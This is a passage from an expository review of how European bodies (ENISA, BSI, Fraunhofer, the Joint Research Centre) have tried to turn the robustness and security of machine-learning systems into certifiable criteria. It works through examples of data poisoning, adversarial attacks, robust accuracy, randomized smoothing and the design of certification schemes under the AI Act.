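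Some evidence suggests that ordinary security deserves the most attention. *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI* (Polemi and Praça, 2023) cites a survey by Grosse and colleagues of 139 industrial practitioners, in which most of the reported attacks concerned the surrounding IT infrastructure. Only about three respondents (2.1 per cent) reported adversarial examples, and about two (1.4 per cent) reported poisoning. But successful poisoning is hard to notice, so the low figures may partly reflect undiscovered attacks.

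The argument works best where a standard treats software as an asset to protect. A thief can copy a file of model parameters like any other file, and the same security controls protect against theft. The argument works less well where a standard calls for checking what the software does, because a trained model has no complete specification to check against. Bezombes and colleagues concede much of this, including the difficulty of exhaustive testing.

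They also note that ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO 9001 apply to organisations, so a certificate under either standard covers a company's management and not a particular model. They recommend a separate risk analysis to choose measures for a particular system, for which a company could use an ETSI method or the first part of the Common Criteria. Those methods can identify poisoning as a threat but do not provide the missing specification.

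### A poisoned dataset under an access-control rule

Suppose the hypothetical company that sorts photographs of damaged cars has 100,000 labelled training photographs and follows the general access control rule that people get only the rights their role requires. ENISA lists this rule first among its 37 controls and applies it to training data as well as to the model's code and configuration.

The rule stops an outsider from changing the labels, because the outsider has no permission to write to the database. This protects the company from poisoning even if its security officer doesn't know the term.

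Suppose a repair shop bribes one of the company's labellers to mark 200 photographs of scratched doors as total losses. Labelling is this person's job, so the access rule permits every change. The log records who made the changes and when, but not that they were wrong. A quality rule may help. If a colleague checks a random sample of 500 photographs, it will contain one of the 200 on average, and none of them about 37 per cent of the time. If honest labellers get 1 per cent of labels wrong, the colleague can also expect about five honest errors in the sample, so a sixth wrong label is unlikely to cause alarm.

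An access rule also does not help a company that downloads a public photo collection somebody has already poisoned. ENISA wants companies that use public image libraries to ask whether they can trust the people who contributed and labelled the pictures.

Guidance could close part of this gap by advising the company to let no one approve their own labels and to assess a public collection as carefully as a paid supplier. ENISA adds two measures beyond access control: removing suspicious samples before training and testing the finished model for signs of poisoning. One such test, STRIP, disturbs an input heavily and measures how much the predictions vary. The label of an ordinary picture usually changes, while a picture with a backdoor trigger tends to keep the label the attacker chose. But the tester needs a picture that contains the trigger, and ENISA warns that the method may take too much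 computing time for large datasets.

Neither measure has an agreed passing threshold. Even if the company truthfully reported that it had removed 150 suspicious photographs, the auditor would not know whether 50 poisoned ones remained. Bezombes and colleagues say the specifics of data poisoning are still being actively researched, so rewording existing standards would not be enough here.

### What remained open

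Bezombes and colleagues found a similar problem with traceability, the ability to establish where data and components came from and what happened to them. ISO 9001 covers the traceability of processes, but data have more complicated histories. The car company might crop, mirror and brighten a downloaded photograph to make extra training examples. If the source turns out to be poisoned, the company has to find every copy and every model it trained on them. Bezombes and colleagues are not quite consistent about the cause. They write in their analysis that standards do not fully address traceability, but in their conclusions that several standards and drafts cover it well and that practice lags behind. The remedy depends on which is true, because standards committees can fill gaps in the standards but have no power to make companies follow them.

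They also found too few reliable metrics. Two common ones are precision, the share of the model's alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of true cases that it finds. If the car company's network reports 100 total losses, 90 of them correctly, and there were 120 in all, then

precision = 90 / 100 = 90 per cent, and recall = 90 / 120 = 75 per cent.

Users who know the normal values can treat a sudden drop as a possible sign of an attack. Bezombes and colleagues acknowledge that this works better against large-scale attacks than against specific ones. One fraudulent claim would lower precision only from 90 to 89.1 per cent, and the insurer could calculate that drop only after learning which cars were really beyond repair.

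Metrics for robustness were even less mature. Researchers tested attacks and defences under different conditions, so it was often unclear which ones worked in which circumstances, and a committee had little basis for choosing a threshold. Testing procedures had the same weakness. Bezombes and colleagues expected the first standards to need regular revision. Like Berghoff and colleagues, they worried about systems that keep learning in operation, which might need to be continuously validated and even certified. They thought this was possible in principle, but researchers were still working out how. Some of the missing criteria may come from CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, a draft standard on AI cybersecurity that reached its enquiry stage in May 2026.

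Even good metrics need competent people to apply them. Bezombes and colleagues found no standard that adequately described the skills, including cybersecurity skills, needed by the people and organisations that audit, test or certify AI systems. They warned that incompetent assessors could make bad assessments and even distort the market. AIC4 already has this problem, since most of its auditors are accountants. ISO and IEC were preparing a project on the competence of those who audit AI management systems. It was unclear whether that would be enough, and judging how a company manages AI takes different skills from attacking a model.

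Overlap between standards committees was another risk. CEN and CENELEC had one joint committee for cybersecurity and another for AI, and both had reasons to deal with properties such as robustness. A company could face two standards with different tests for the same property. Several of the report's eight recommendations therefore concern coordination, including common terminology and formal links between the committees. The report also recommends technical guidance on applying software standards to AI, standards that reflect the peculiarities of machine learning, and standards on assessors' tools and competence.

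### Three layers and a survey

Companies could not wait for all these standards. Polemi and Praça collected existing good practices for ENISA in June 2023, at the European Commission's request, and arranged them in three layers. The first layer covers the IT infrastructure an AI system runs on, the second covers the risks particular to AI, and the third covers the needs of an economic sector. An electricity company that uses AI to monitor smart meters would first secure its servers and networks, then protect the model and its training data, and finally consider problems of the energy sector, such as outdated control systems and remote maintenance.

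The framework is mostly a sorted reading list. Its third layer covers only energy, health care, cars and telecommunications, the sectors for which Polemi and Praça found relevant guidelines. The gaps they identify are more informative. They report that no evaluation methods were available yet for developing certification schemes for AI products, and they expect an evaluation against fixed requirements to become outdated quickly because AI systems change. They also mention, drawing on an ETSI draft, the familiar problem that testers do not know every correct result in advance.

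At the end of the chapter on general IT security, Polemi and Praça write that no new standards or laws are needed, only guidelines, good practices and tools. This is hard to reconcile with the report of three months earlier, in which Bezombes and colleagues asked for new standards on assessors' competence. The claim is easier to defend for general IT security than for AI-specific tests, which at that time had no agreed methods or thresholds.

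Polemi and Praça also sent a questionnaire to national authorities responsible for cybersecurity or AI. It had 30 questions, 14 of them mandatory, and ten member states replied. The table shows the answers most relevant to security evaluation.

| Subject of the question | What the ten countries reported |
|---|---|
| Guidance on AI security | Four mentioned related measures, and two had guidance covering the AI life cycle |
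| Test environments | Three had them, but for IT in general |
| Metrics that developers must use | Nothing specific to AI |
| Handling of AI incidents | Three relied on ordinary incident reporting |
| Measures for judging whether controls are appropriate | One published criteria catalogues for cloud services, including AI |
| Quality and integrity of training data | One kept a register of AI systems and the measures taken to secure them |
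| Auditors and certification bodies for AI security | Nothing specific to AI |
| Methods for evaluating the security of AI systems | Nothing specific to AI |

Polemi and Praça do not name the countries, but the one with criteria catalogues seems to be Germany, which has C5 and AIC4. They conclude that the authorities' readiness was low. Ten replies from the EU's 27 states are a small sample, and authorities with something to report were probably more likely to answer, so readiness across the EU may have been even lower. But the AI Act was still a proposal, and several authorities said they were waiting to learn from it what they had to do. The survey is therefore better evidence that nobody had yet built a system of AI security evaluation than that the authorities had neglected a duty.

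### Securing the system around the model

In September 2023 the European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, published *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, which sets out guiding principles for the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15 of the proposed Act. The main principle is that the requirement applies to the AI system as a whole and not directly to the model, which is an essential component but not a system by itself. The developer should assess the risks of the whole design and then combine proven security practices with AI-specific controls, as a continuous process. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the final Act's provisions on robustness and cybersecurity.

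This makes the weakness of individual models less decisive. The car company's network failed on most photographs when the attacker could make larger changes. If an appraiser inspects every supposed total loss before the insurer pays, a manipulated photograph may make the insurer pay for an unnecessary visit instead of a car. By the Joint Research Centre's reasoning, a system with such a model may still comply if other measures effectively reduce the risk.

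The evaluator then has to examine more than the model, which is awkward when different companies control different parts. The car company supplies the network, but the insurer decides whether to send an appraiser. An audit of the supplier alone cannot establish that the whole system is secure, and its result would no longer apply if the insurer began to pay automatically, even with the same network. Protective components also add risks. Bezombes and colleagues give the example of a supervising system that switches off a self-driving car when it detects abnormal conditions. An attacker who learned to trigger that system could stop the car without fooling the model that steers it.

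The Joint Research Centre concedes in its European Commission report that outside measures may not always suffice, and that some high-risk systems using emerging AI technologies may be unable to comply at all. The proposed Act allowed high-risk systems onto the European market only if they met its requirements, so the developers of these systems would have had to change the technology or give up the high-risk use.

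## Turning robustness into something testable, 2021 to 2023

An evaluator who judges a whole system, as the Joint Research Centre recommends, still needs to know how often its model fails under attack. An insurer may need only occasional checks by an appraiser if manipulated photographs rarely fool the model, but somebody has to look at every car if they nearly always do. Between 2021 and 2023, German researchers and testers tried to work out how to measure this failure rate and how an auditor could use the result.

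### A scorecard for auditability

In October 2020 and October 2021 the BSI held workshops in Berlin with the TÜV association, which represents Germany's technical inspection companies, and Fraunhofer HHI, a research institute. After the first, Berghoff, Biggio and colleagues (2021) reported in *Towards Auditable AI Systems* that there was no generally applicable set of criteria and tools for showing rigorously that an AI system makes few enough errors. Some properties an evaluator might want to verify, including robustness, had no clear formal definition. They advised starting with a few critical uses, keeping the task and the model as simple as possible, and finding out which tests worked before writing general guidelines and standards. The BSI had instead begun with general criteria in AIC4, published three months before the paper.

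The second workshop produced the Certification Readiness Matrix, a grid for tracking progress in how far auditors can examine each aspect of an AI system at each stage of its life. Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Towards Auditable AI Systems*, a sequel with the same main title as the earlier paper. The rows are the life-cycle phases, followed by the system's surroundings (the organisation that runs it, the use it serves and the physical world). The columns are seven technical aspects.

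| Column | What it covers | Auditability in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Resistance to attacks, including attacks specific to AI | Most work still to do |
| Safety | Protection of people, organisations and property from harm | Most work still to do |
| Performance | Results on the relevant metrics | Partly good |
| Robustness | Coping with natural variation in the inputs | Most work still to do |
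| Interpretability and explainability | Whether people can understand how the system decides | Most work still to do |
| Traceability | Records of design decisions, data, models and tests | Among the best |
| Risk management | Finding, ranking and reducing risks | Among the best |

Each cell can hold a score from 0 (no audit is possible) to 10 (a full audit is possible). For example, the cell for training and traceability concerns whether an auditor could reconstruct which data and settings produced a model. A high score there means suitable audit methods exist, though a particular company may still keep poor records.

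Berghoff and colleagues scored the applications described in the workshop's ten talks and put the highest score in each cell of the grid. If a car application scored 3 and a medical one scored 6, the cell would show 6. The grid therefore shows the best that anyone could do in principle. Different cells may reflect different applications, so there may be no single product as auditable as the whole grid suggests. Berghoff and colleagues based the scores on their own experience and intuition, and warned readers not to overrate them. They planned to work out proper rules for scoring within a year.

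The pattern is more believable than the individual scores. Traceability and risk management scored well because an auditor can examine them with established methods, mostly by reading records. The aspects that need the most work are those that require finding out how the model behaves. A talk on biometrics at the workshop showed that a system can perform well without being secure. Existing schemes, including the Common Criteria, limit how often a face or fingerprint reader may accept the wrong person. A reader can meet that limit in ordinary tests and still admit an attacker who presents an adversarial example. Berghoff and colleagues thought breakthroughs that would make AI systems fully auditable were unlikely in the near future.

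A year later, little had changed. In *Towards Secure AI Systems*, a BSI presentation at an ENISA conference in June 2023, von Twickel (2023) concluded that the methods and tools for auditing AI either did not exist yet or were not practical enough. The presentation still used the May 2022 grid. Its open tasks included indicators of trustworthiness, a catalogue of requirements that auditors could adapt to any use, and shared data and scenarios that would make audit results comparable.

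### One requirement, two tests

By then the BSI had tried some requirements on a working network. Together with the car parts maker ZF and the test laboratory TÜViT, it had reviewed the safety and security standards for cars, looked for gaps on AI, and written 50 requirements. In *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications*, Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues applied three of them to traffic sign recognition, which they had chosen from ten uses of AI in cars mainly because it was easy to test. They trained a ResNet-18, a common network design for image recognition, on a public collection of German signs in 43 classes. According to von Twickel, it was more than 99 per cent accurate on ordinary pictures.

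Under Requirement 7, the system's performance must stay within the allowed worst-case error. An auditor can't test this as written, so the auditor first chooses and justifies the missing parameters, then describes the test and gives a verdict of pass or fail. Alagarswamy and colleagues chose accuracy as the measure of performance, 90 per cent as the minimum, and heavy rain as the worst case. They used software to add rain to 2,580 pictures, and the network failed the test, classifying 2,031 of them correctly, or 78.7 per cent. Then they replaced the rain with an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the fast gradient sign step and pulls the picture back whenever the total change exceeds a set limit. The network failed again, with 552 correct, or 21.4 per cent.

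The exercise shows that an auditor can turn a vague requirement into a test with a clear verdict, but that the verdict depends heavily on the parameters. With a minimum of 75 per cent, the same network would have passed in the rain and failed under attack, even though the wording of Requirement 7 stayed the same. Alagarswamy and colleagues offered their values only as examples and wanted experts on the application to justify the real ones.

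They give the limit on the attack as 0.3 without a unit. If colour values ran from 0 to 1 and the limit applied to each value separately, as is common, the attacker could move every value by about 77 of 255 steps, which anyone looking at the picture would notice. The result would then be weak evidence of how the network performs under changes of 2 steps. The attack also altered digital files, whereas Alagarswamy and colleagues consider attacks on the physical signs the greater threat.

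The network met the other two requirements. The code confirmed that the developers had kept training and test pictures apart, and heat maps for 60 pictures per class showed that the network relied mostly on the middle of the picture, where the sign is. An auditor who checked only these two requirements would not have discovered the 21.4 per cent.

Nolte and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act has a robustness requirement for accidental disturbances, such as the rain, and a separate cybersecurity requirement for deliberate ones, such as the attack. The columns of the BSI's grid are divided in the same way. Machine learning researchers use "robust" for both kinds of resistance, which is why the usual measure of resistance to attack is called robust accuracy.

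### From protection needs to a documented argument

The Fraunhofer IAIS assessment catalogue sets out a procedure for choosing the parameters that Requirement 7 leaves open. The institute published the catalogue in German in July 2021 and in English, as *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, in January 2023. The procedure begins with the damage an application could cause and ends with a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The hypothetical company that sorts photographs of damaged cars could follow it like this.

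The company first rates its protection needs as low, medium or high in six areas: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. It can skip any area rated low. The catalogue does not allow a low rating for reliability, on the grounds that random outputs could replace the model if errors did not matter.

The company analyses the risks in the other areas. Under robustness, it lists everything that might disturb the photographs, such as dusk, rain, a dirty lens or a dishonest claimant, and estimates how often each will occur, how severe it will be and what damage it could cause. It then sets what the catalogue calls the application boundary, the level of disturbance up to which the network has to give correct answers. A photograph taken at dusk might fall inside the boundary and one taken through a half-covered lens outside it. The company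 needs a way to detect photographs outside the boundary and pass them to an appraiser.

The company next sets objectives, in measurable form where possible. For each kind of disturbance inside the boundary, it chooses a metric and a target range, and explains why that range suits the application. It might require 90 per cent accuracy at dusk and 70 per cent when an attacker may change each colour value by 2 steps. Finally, it documents what it has done to the data, the network, the surrounding system and the running service, tests the results against its targets, and argues that it has met them. It has to record any target it missed and discuss conflicts between areas, for instance where more transparency would help an attacker.

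AIC4 also has providers test robustness against targets they set themselves. The Fraunhofer catalogue goes further by requiring providers to document their reasons for each target, so an assessor can reject a weak target without proving that a better one exists. Like AIC4, though, the catalogue sets no thresholds, and a skilful writer could still make a poor target sound reasonable. Assessors can guard against this by running their own tests, which the catalogue recommends when an assessment must provide more assurance.

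The catalogue also requires the documentation to show that the test data vary enough to expose failures on inputs unlike the training data. For example, if a developer trains and tests a network only on pictures turned by 90 degrees, the result will look good, but the network may still fail at 45 degrees.

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025), in *AI Certification and Assessment Catalogues*, found that the catalogue they tried gave the evaluation a good structure but could be cumbersome and slow. Their system no longer had an active development team, and they stress how much an assessment depends on complete documentation. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) reports that in a trial of the Fraunhofer catalogue, the first step, profiling the system, was easy because the assessors had already researched the system thoroughly.

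### What an attack test measures

A target such as "70 per cent under attack" refers to robust accuracy. For a model f, test pictures x₁ to xₙ with correct labels y₁ to yₙ, and changes of size at most ε,

robust accuracy = (number of pictures xᵢ with f(x′) = yᵢ for every x′ with ‖x′ − xᵢ‖ ≤ ε) / n.

A picture counts only if the model correctly labels both it and every altered version within the limit. The double bars stand for a measure of size, which the tester has to choose. One common choice, the maximum norm, is the largest change to any single colour value, as in the car company's limit of 2 steps. Another, the Euclidean norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. When ε is zero, robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy, and it can only fall or stay level as ε grows.

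Nobody can check every altered version of a picture. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and if each can change by up to 2 steps in either direction, there are up to 5^150,528 versions. Testers therefore use attacks to search for ones the model gets wrong.

Suppose a model labels 950 of 1,000 pictures correctly. An evaluator runs an attack with a fixed ε, and the model mislabels 250 of those 950. It still labels 700 correctly, so its robust accuracy is at most 70 per cent. The evaluator then runs a stronger attack with the same ε, and the model mislabels 300 of the remaining 700. Robust accuracy is now at most 40 per cent, although the model has not changed. For each of the 550 pictures on which an attack succeeded, the evaluator can produce an altered version that proves the failure. Nobody has yet found such a version for the other 400, but a third attack might succeed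 on some of them.

An attack test therefore gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so it can show that a model misses a target but not that it meets one. The traffic sign network's failure is conclusive for the pictures and the limit in that test, because its robust accuracy there cannot exceed 21.4 per cent. The car company's 73 per cent is much weaker evidence that its model meets the 70 per cent target, because a better attack than the one it ran might have pushed the figure below 70.

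Since any successful attack counts, evaluators should combine their attacks picture by picture. In the example, the stronger attack, run alone on all 950 pictures, might leave 520, because some pictures that survive it do not survive the weaker one. Reporting the attacks separately, as 70 and 52 per cent, would hide the fact that only 40 per cent survived both.

### Proving that no attack will work

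A mathematical guarantee, by contrast, gives a lower bound on robustness. In 2021, Berghoff and colleagues described one family of methods for this, called abstract interpretation. The evaluator represents all permitted versions of a picture as a single shape and computes how each layer of the network changes that shape.

The simplest shape is a range for each value. Suppose part of a network computes 2a − b, where a may lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. The result then lies between 0.5 and 1.1. The evaluator carries such ranges through to the network's output. If the lowest possible score for "stop sign" is above the highest possible score for every other label, no permitted change can alter the answer.

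The ranges are usually wider than the results that can occur, because a and b may depend on the same pixels and never reach their extremes together. The method can therefore fail to prove that a safe picture is safe. More precise shapes reduce this problem but take more computing. In 2021 the methods that gave complete certainty worked only for small and medium networks, and mostly for changes to individual values. Work on rotations and other geometric changes had only just begun.

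Randomized smoothing can handle larger networks because it does not depend on their inner structure. It wraps the network f in a new model g. Given a picture, g makes many copies, adds random noise to every colour value, has f label each copy, and returns the most frequent label. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let pA be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most frequent label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the answer of g stays the same for every change whose Euclidean size is less than

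R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. It gives 0 for a probability of 0.5 and about 1.28 for 0.9.

The formula works because a small change to the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds overlap so much that the votes can't change by more than a calculable amount. The larger the winner's lead, the further the cloud has to move before the runner-up could catch up. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1,

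R = 0.25 · (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

The evaluator has to estimate the probabilities by sampling. If f labels 9,100 of 10,000 noisy copies as a stop sign, the evaluator can be 99.9 per cent confident that pA is at least 0.9, and so that pB is at most 0.1. The guarantee therefore also holds with 99.9 per cent confidence.

Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that g labels correctly with a radius R of at least ε. It is a lower bound on g's robust accuracy, apart from a small chance of sampling error. If 350 of 1,000 pictures qualify, and g still labels 400 correctly under attacks with the same ε and norm, its robust accuracy is between 35 and 40 per cent, a range more useful to a buyer than either number alone.

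### What a guarantee leaves out

A radius of 0.64 is small, even though colour values run only from 0 to 1, because the Euclidean norm combines the changes to all 150,528 values. An attacker who spread the change evenly could move each value by less than half a step out of 255. The car company's attack of 2 steps on every value has a Euclidean size of about 3.0, nearly five times the radius, so the guarantee would not cover it. Nor would it usually cover a rotated photograph, a sticker on a sign or a rainstorm, since these change many values by large amounts. Berghoff and colleagues mention certified defences for stickers and similar patches, but found that certified defences against other kinds of attack would severely reduce performance on ordinary inputs.

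The guarantee also covers only the stability of an answer. If g mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, the proof can show that g will make the same mistake on every slightly altered version of the picture. Each proof applies to only one picture. Berghoff and colleagues point out that to show a system is robust, an evaluator would have to prove the property for all future inputs, which is rarely feasible.

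Accuracy falls because the network has to recognise pictures through heavy noise. More noise increases σ in the formula but usually lowers pA, so a developer cannot enlarge the radius indefinitely. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49 per cent at a radius of 0.5.

Certification also takes a lot of computing, since certifying 1,000 pictures with 10,000 copies each requires 10 million runs of the network. The service then has to keep using g in operation, which takes many runs for every photograph a customer sends. If a provider certifies g but runs f alone to save money, the certificate does not apply to the product, so an auditor should check which of the two is in use.

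Later research has reduced the loss of accuracy. Cohen and colleagues had also proved that the same noise and the same two probabilities cannot guarantee a larger radius, so much of the improvement had to come from networks that handle noise better. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues used a ready-made image generation model to remove the noise before classifying the picture, which raised certified accuracy on ImageNet to 71 per cent at the same radius. This makes guarantees more useful for small changes, but the radius does not cover larger ones, and the extra model requires more computation.

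In 2025 and 2026 evaluators still lacked agreed rules for using such results. Nolte and colleagues found in 2025 that the AI Act does not explain what role accuracy should play in measuring robustness and cybersecurity. A certified accuracy of 71 per cent also describes a model, not a whole system, and neither the formula nor the Act determines whether it is enough for a car or an insurer. The Act provides, however, for the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which could eventually supply such rules.

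### Wording a criterion

Defences that developers test only against fixed attacks look stronger than they are. A criterion should therefore specify what the attacker may change and leave the choice of attack to the evaluator. "At least 70 per cent accuracy under PGD" is a poor criterion, because a developer can prepare for PGD and nothing else. A better one for the car company might read:

*On 1,000 photographs that the developer has not seen, an evaluator who knows the network and its defences must not be able, within ten working days, to reduce accuracy below 70 per cent by changing each colour value by at most 2 steps.*

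The new photographs keep the developer from tuning the network to the test. Full knowledge lets the evaluator design attacks against the specific defence, and the time limit determines when the test ends, much as attack potential does under the Common Criteria. If the evaluator cannot get accuracy below 73 per cent, the report should state robust accuracy as "at most 73 per cent" and list the attacks, so that a later evaluator can start with them.

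With this wording, two laboratories can reach different verdicts on the same product, because a skilled evaluator may break a network that a mediocre one would pass. A scheme could reduce the difference by requiring every laboratory to run a minimum set of attacks before trying its own. A buyer who needs an assured minimum should instead ask for certified accuracy, with the norm and radius written into the criterion, and accept that the assurance does not cover larger perturbations.

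## Fitting machine learning into the EU's certification schemes, 2023 to 2026

A security criterion is not binding until a certification scheme adopts it. Under the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, ENISA drafts these schemes with outside experts, and the European Commission turns the drafts into law. The first scheme, EUCC, applies the Common Criteria to IT products and has been in use since February 2025. A scheme for cloud services, EUCS, was still unfinished in January 2026. ENISA wanted to know whether it could extend these two schemes to AI instead of starting a new one.

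Certification is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act gives developers a reason to seek it. If a high-risk AI system has a certificate from an EU scheme, authorities must presume that it meets the Act's cybersecurity requirement, as far as the certificate covers that requirement. If a scheme's criteria are weak, an insecure system could therefore be presumed to comply.

### ENISA's study and its risk method

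ENISA presented its feasibility study at a conference on 6 February 2024. According to the slides for that talk, *European Approach to AI Cybersecurity* (ENISA, 2024), the study starts from use cases instead of looking for requirements that suit every AI system. *AI and Cybersecurity* (Pascu, 2025), a talk by an ENISA expert almost a year later, lists differences between the use cases, including the laws that apply, the likely attackers, how the developer maintains the system, what an evaluator has to do, and how reliable the system must be. ENISA took advice from members of its existing expert groups, including those for EUCC and EUCS, and from the Commission, standards bodies and member states.

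To decide how much security each case in the study calls for, ENISA started with its own method for assessing an economic sector. Assessors estimate how much harm an attack could do in the sector and how much effort attackers would put into it, then use these estimates to decide how secure a product has to be and how thoroughly it should be evaluated.

ENISA adapted the first steps of this method. Assessors list the assets that need protection as described in ISO/IEC 27005, the general standard on information security risks. They take ordinary threats, such as stolen passwords, from the same standard. Threats to data and models, such as poisoning, backdoors and model inversion (a form of extraction), come from ISO/IEC 27090, a standard on AI security that was still a draft at the time. The assessors then estimate consequences, likelihood and attack potential as in the original method.

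This combination puts AI-specific threats on the same scale as ordinary ones, so an assessor can conclude that a stolen password matters more than an adversarial example. But the likelihood estimates depend on good evidence, and there are few reliable figures on attacks against models.

### A tool for detecting osteoporosis

In ENISA's medical imaging case, a private clinic buys access to a cloud platform where customers can train their own models. The clinic uses its patients' X-rays, age, gender and body mass to train a model that detects osteoporosis, a disease that makes bones brittle. It then sells the finished tool to other private clinics.

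By putting the tool on the market, the clinic takes on a manufacturer's duties. The tool may count as a medical device that an outside body has to assess. If it does, the AI Act also applies, but the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products, does not. The cloud platform in principle falls outside the AI Act. The clinic is therefore responsible for the model's security, even though it trained the model on another company's computers.

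The AI Act and the rules on medical devices set out the cybersecurity requirements in general terms. ENISA points out that someone has to translate such requirements into specific ones for the system's components. For instance, a requirement to resist data poisoning might become a rule that two radiologists approve every label before training.

The risk assessment shows which of these specific requirements matter most. A simplified version, with invented entries, could look like this.

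| Scenario | What the attacker needs | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| An employee changes the labels of some X-rays before training | Access to the clinic's records | The tool misses cases at every clinic that buys it |
| Someone alters one X-ray so that the model errs | Access to the image before the tool receives it, and some knowledge of the model | One patient gets a wrong result |
| A customer queries the tool to reconstruct training data | A purchased copy, time and expertise | Health data of former patients leak |
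| Someone steals an administrator's password for the platform | A convincing email | The attacker can copy or replace the data and the model |

The adversarial X-ray is the least worrying entry. Anyone who can alter an image on its way to the tool can probably also alter the result in the patient's file, which requires no knowledge of machine learning. Changing labels takes the attacker less effort and affects far more people, so an evaluator with limited time should start there.

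ENISA names EUCS, applied to AI services in the cloud, as the certification option for this case. EUCS would help with the stolen password, because a cloud scheme covers matters such as how a provider protects administrators' accounts. It would not help with the labels, because the employee who changes them has a legitimate account, like the bribed labeller at the car company. The other clinics buy the tool, not the platform, so they would learn little about it from a certificate for the platform.

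The difficulties that ENISA lists for the case fit this reading: the supply chain, the overlap between medical law and the AI Act, and training and retraining. Retraining is awkward because a certificate refers to the examined model, and the clinic may produce a new one every few months.

### What the two schemes would need

The preliminary results Pascu presented are a list of prerequisites. For EUCC, ENISA would have to develop "extended security functional and assurance components" and protection profiles. For EUCS, it would write extension profiles, sets of extra requirements for a particular use. Pascu also called for ways of combining certificates, organisational standards that cover threats to AI, evaluation standards specific to machine learning, and guidelines for assessing the risks of particular cases.

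Components are the entries in the Common Criteria's catalogues of requirements. A functional component describes what the product does, and an assurance component describes what the developer must hand over and what the evaluator must do with it. If the catalogues lack a suitable component, authors may define a new one, called an extended component.

For the osteoporosis tool, an extended functional component might require the product to refuse any image that differs too much from the X-rays in its training data. An extended assurance component might require the developer to supply a record of who labelled each image, and require the evaluator to have an independent radiologist check a random sample of the labels. A protection profile for X-ray software could combine both components with ordinary requirements for logging and access control, and hospitals could require the software they buy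 to meet it.

The Common Criteria already allow all of this. Writing such a component is easier than agreeing on how to test it. The first component needs a measure and a limit for "too much", and the second needs a sample size and a tolerable number of wrong labels. The rest therefore depends on the evaluation standards on Pascu's list, and in 2023 Bezombes and colleagues found that the metrics and test procedures for those standards were still immature.

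Combined certificates would address the gap between platform and tool. Common Criteria laboratories already do something similar for smart cards. One laboratory evaluates the chip, and another evaluates the software on it, relying on the chip's certificate instead of repeating the work. Pascu wants a "dynamic" form of composition that can combine different kinds of certification, so the clinic might present an EUCS certificate for the platform together with an EUCC certificate for the tool.

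A scheme for combined certificates would have to trace every assumption in one evaluation to a tested claim in another, or to a person responsible for it. Suppose the platform's certificate covers the protection of stored data against outsiders, and the tool's evaluator assumes that the training data were sound. Both certificates could then be correct even though nobody had checked the data's labels.

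Pascu described the results as encouraging but stressed that this was a feasibility study, well short of a complete scheme for AI. She named two unresolved problems: how to handle models that developers retrain or that keep learning, and how qualities outside cybersecurity relate to confidentiality, integrity and availability. ENISA's earlier slides give data quality and explainability as examples of such qualities. Explainability has some value for security, since a doctor who can see which part of the bone led to the osteoporosis tool's verdict may notice a manipulated image. Deciding how much explainability a security certificate should require is much harder.

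### A report that has not appeared

Pascu announced that ENISA would publish the full study on its certification website in the first quarter of 2025 and open a consultation on it. Neither seems to have happened. In June 2026, the reports described on ENISA's *Reports & Analysis* page covered the certification framework, the number of certified products and the Cyber Resilience Act. The certification website's home page, *What is EU Cybersecurity Certification?*, did not mention the study in August 2026. ENISA did open public reviews on other subjects in 2026, including a draft scheme for digital identity wallets.

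The public knows that ENISA considered extending both schemes feasible under certain conditions, but not how it reached that view in the study or how much work it expected each condition to take. Outside experts therefore can't check or correct its reasoning.

ENISA's plans also suggest that AI was not its first priority. In a magazine on certification, ENISA (2025) interviewed Philippe Blot, the deputy head of its certification unit, about what would come next. For EUCC, he named a new technical domain that would set conditions for certifying software at the highest level of the Common Criteria. For EU certification more widely, he mentioned organisations, whole systems and cryptography. He did not mention machine learning. The software domain could still help with machine learning, because laboratories must take into account each technical domain's state-of-the-art documents, and these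 could include an agreed list of attacks on models.

Even a finished proposal would take time to become a certification scheme, and Blot said EUCC had taught him the value of patience. According to the magazine, a group of 20 to 30 experts usually works on a draft scheme for 9 to 12 months. ENISA then invites public comments, the member states give an opinion, and the Commission drafts a regulation and consults the public again.

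### The proposed Cybersecurity Act 2

The European Commission's proposal of 20 January 2026, *The Cybersecurity Act 2*, would replace the 2019 Act. In it, the Commission concedes that the certification framework has shown more potential than practical impact. The first scheme took nearly five years, and political disputes and technical demands delayed the schemes for cloud services and 5G networks.

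The Commission cites AI mainly as a reason for reform. It writes that AI can help defenders detect threats but also gives attackers more to attack, and that AI systems can themselves be targets for manipulation. Its article-by-article explanation of the certification rules does not mention AI. A scheme for AI would still need a separate request from the Commission.

Several general rules in the proposal would make such a scheme easier to produce. ENISA would have 12 months from a request to deliver a draft. Feasibility studies, which the agency already uses, would become a recognised step in preparing schemes and should include outside stakeholders' views. The proposal also provides for extension profiles, the instrument that Pascu wanted for EUCS. Each profile would have to describe its purpose in detail, including the threats it addresses.

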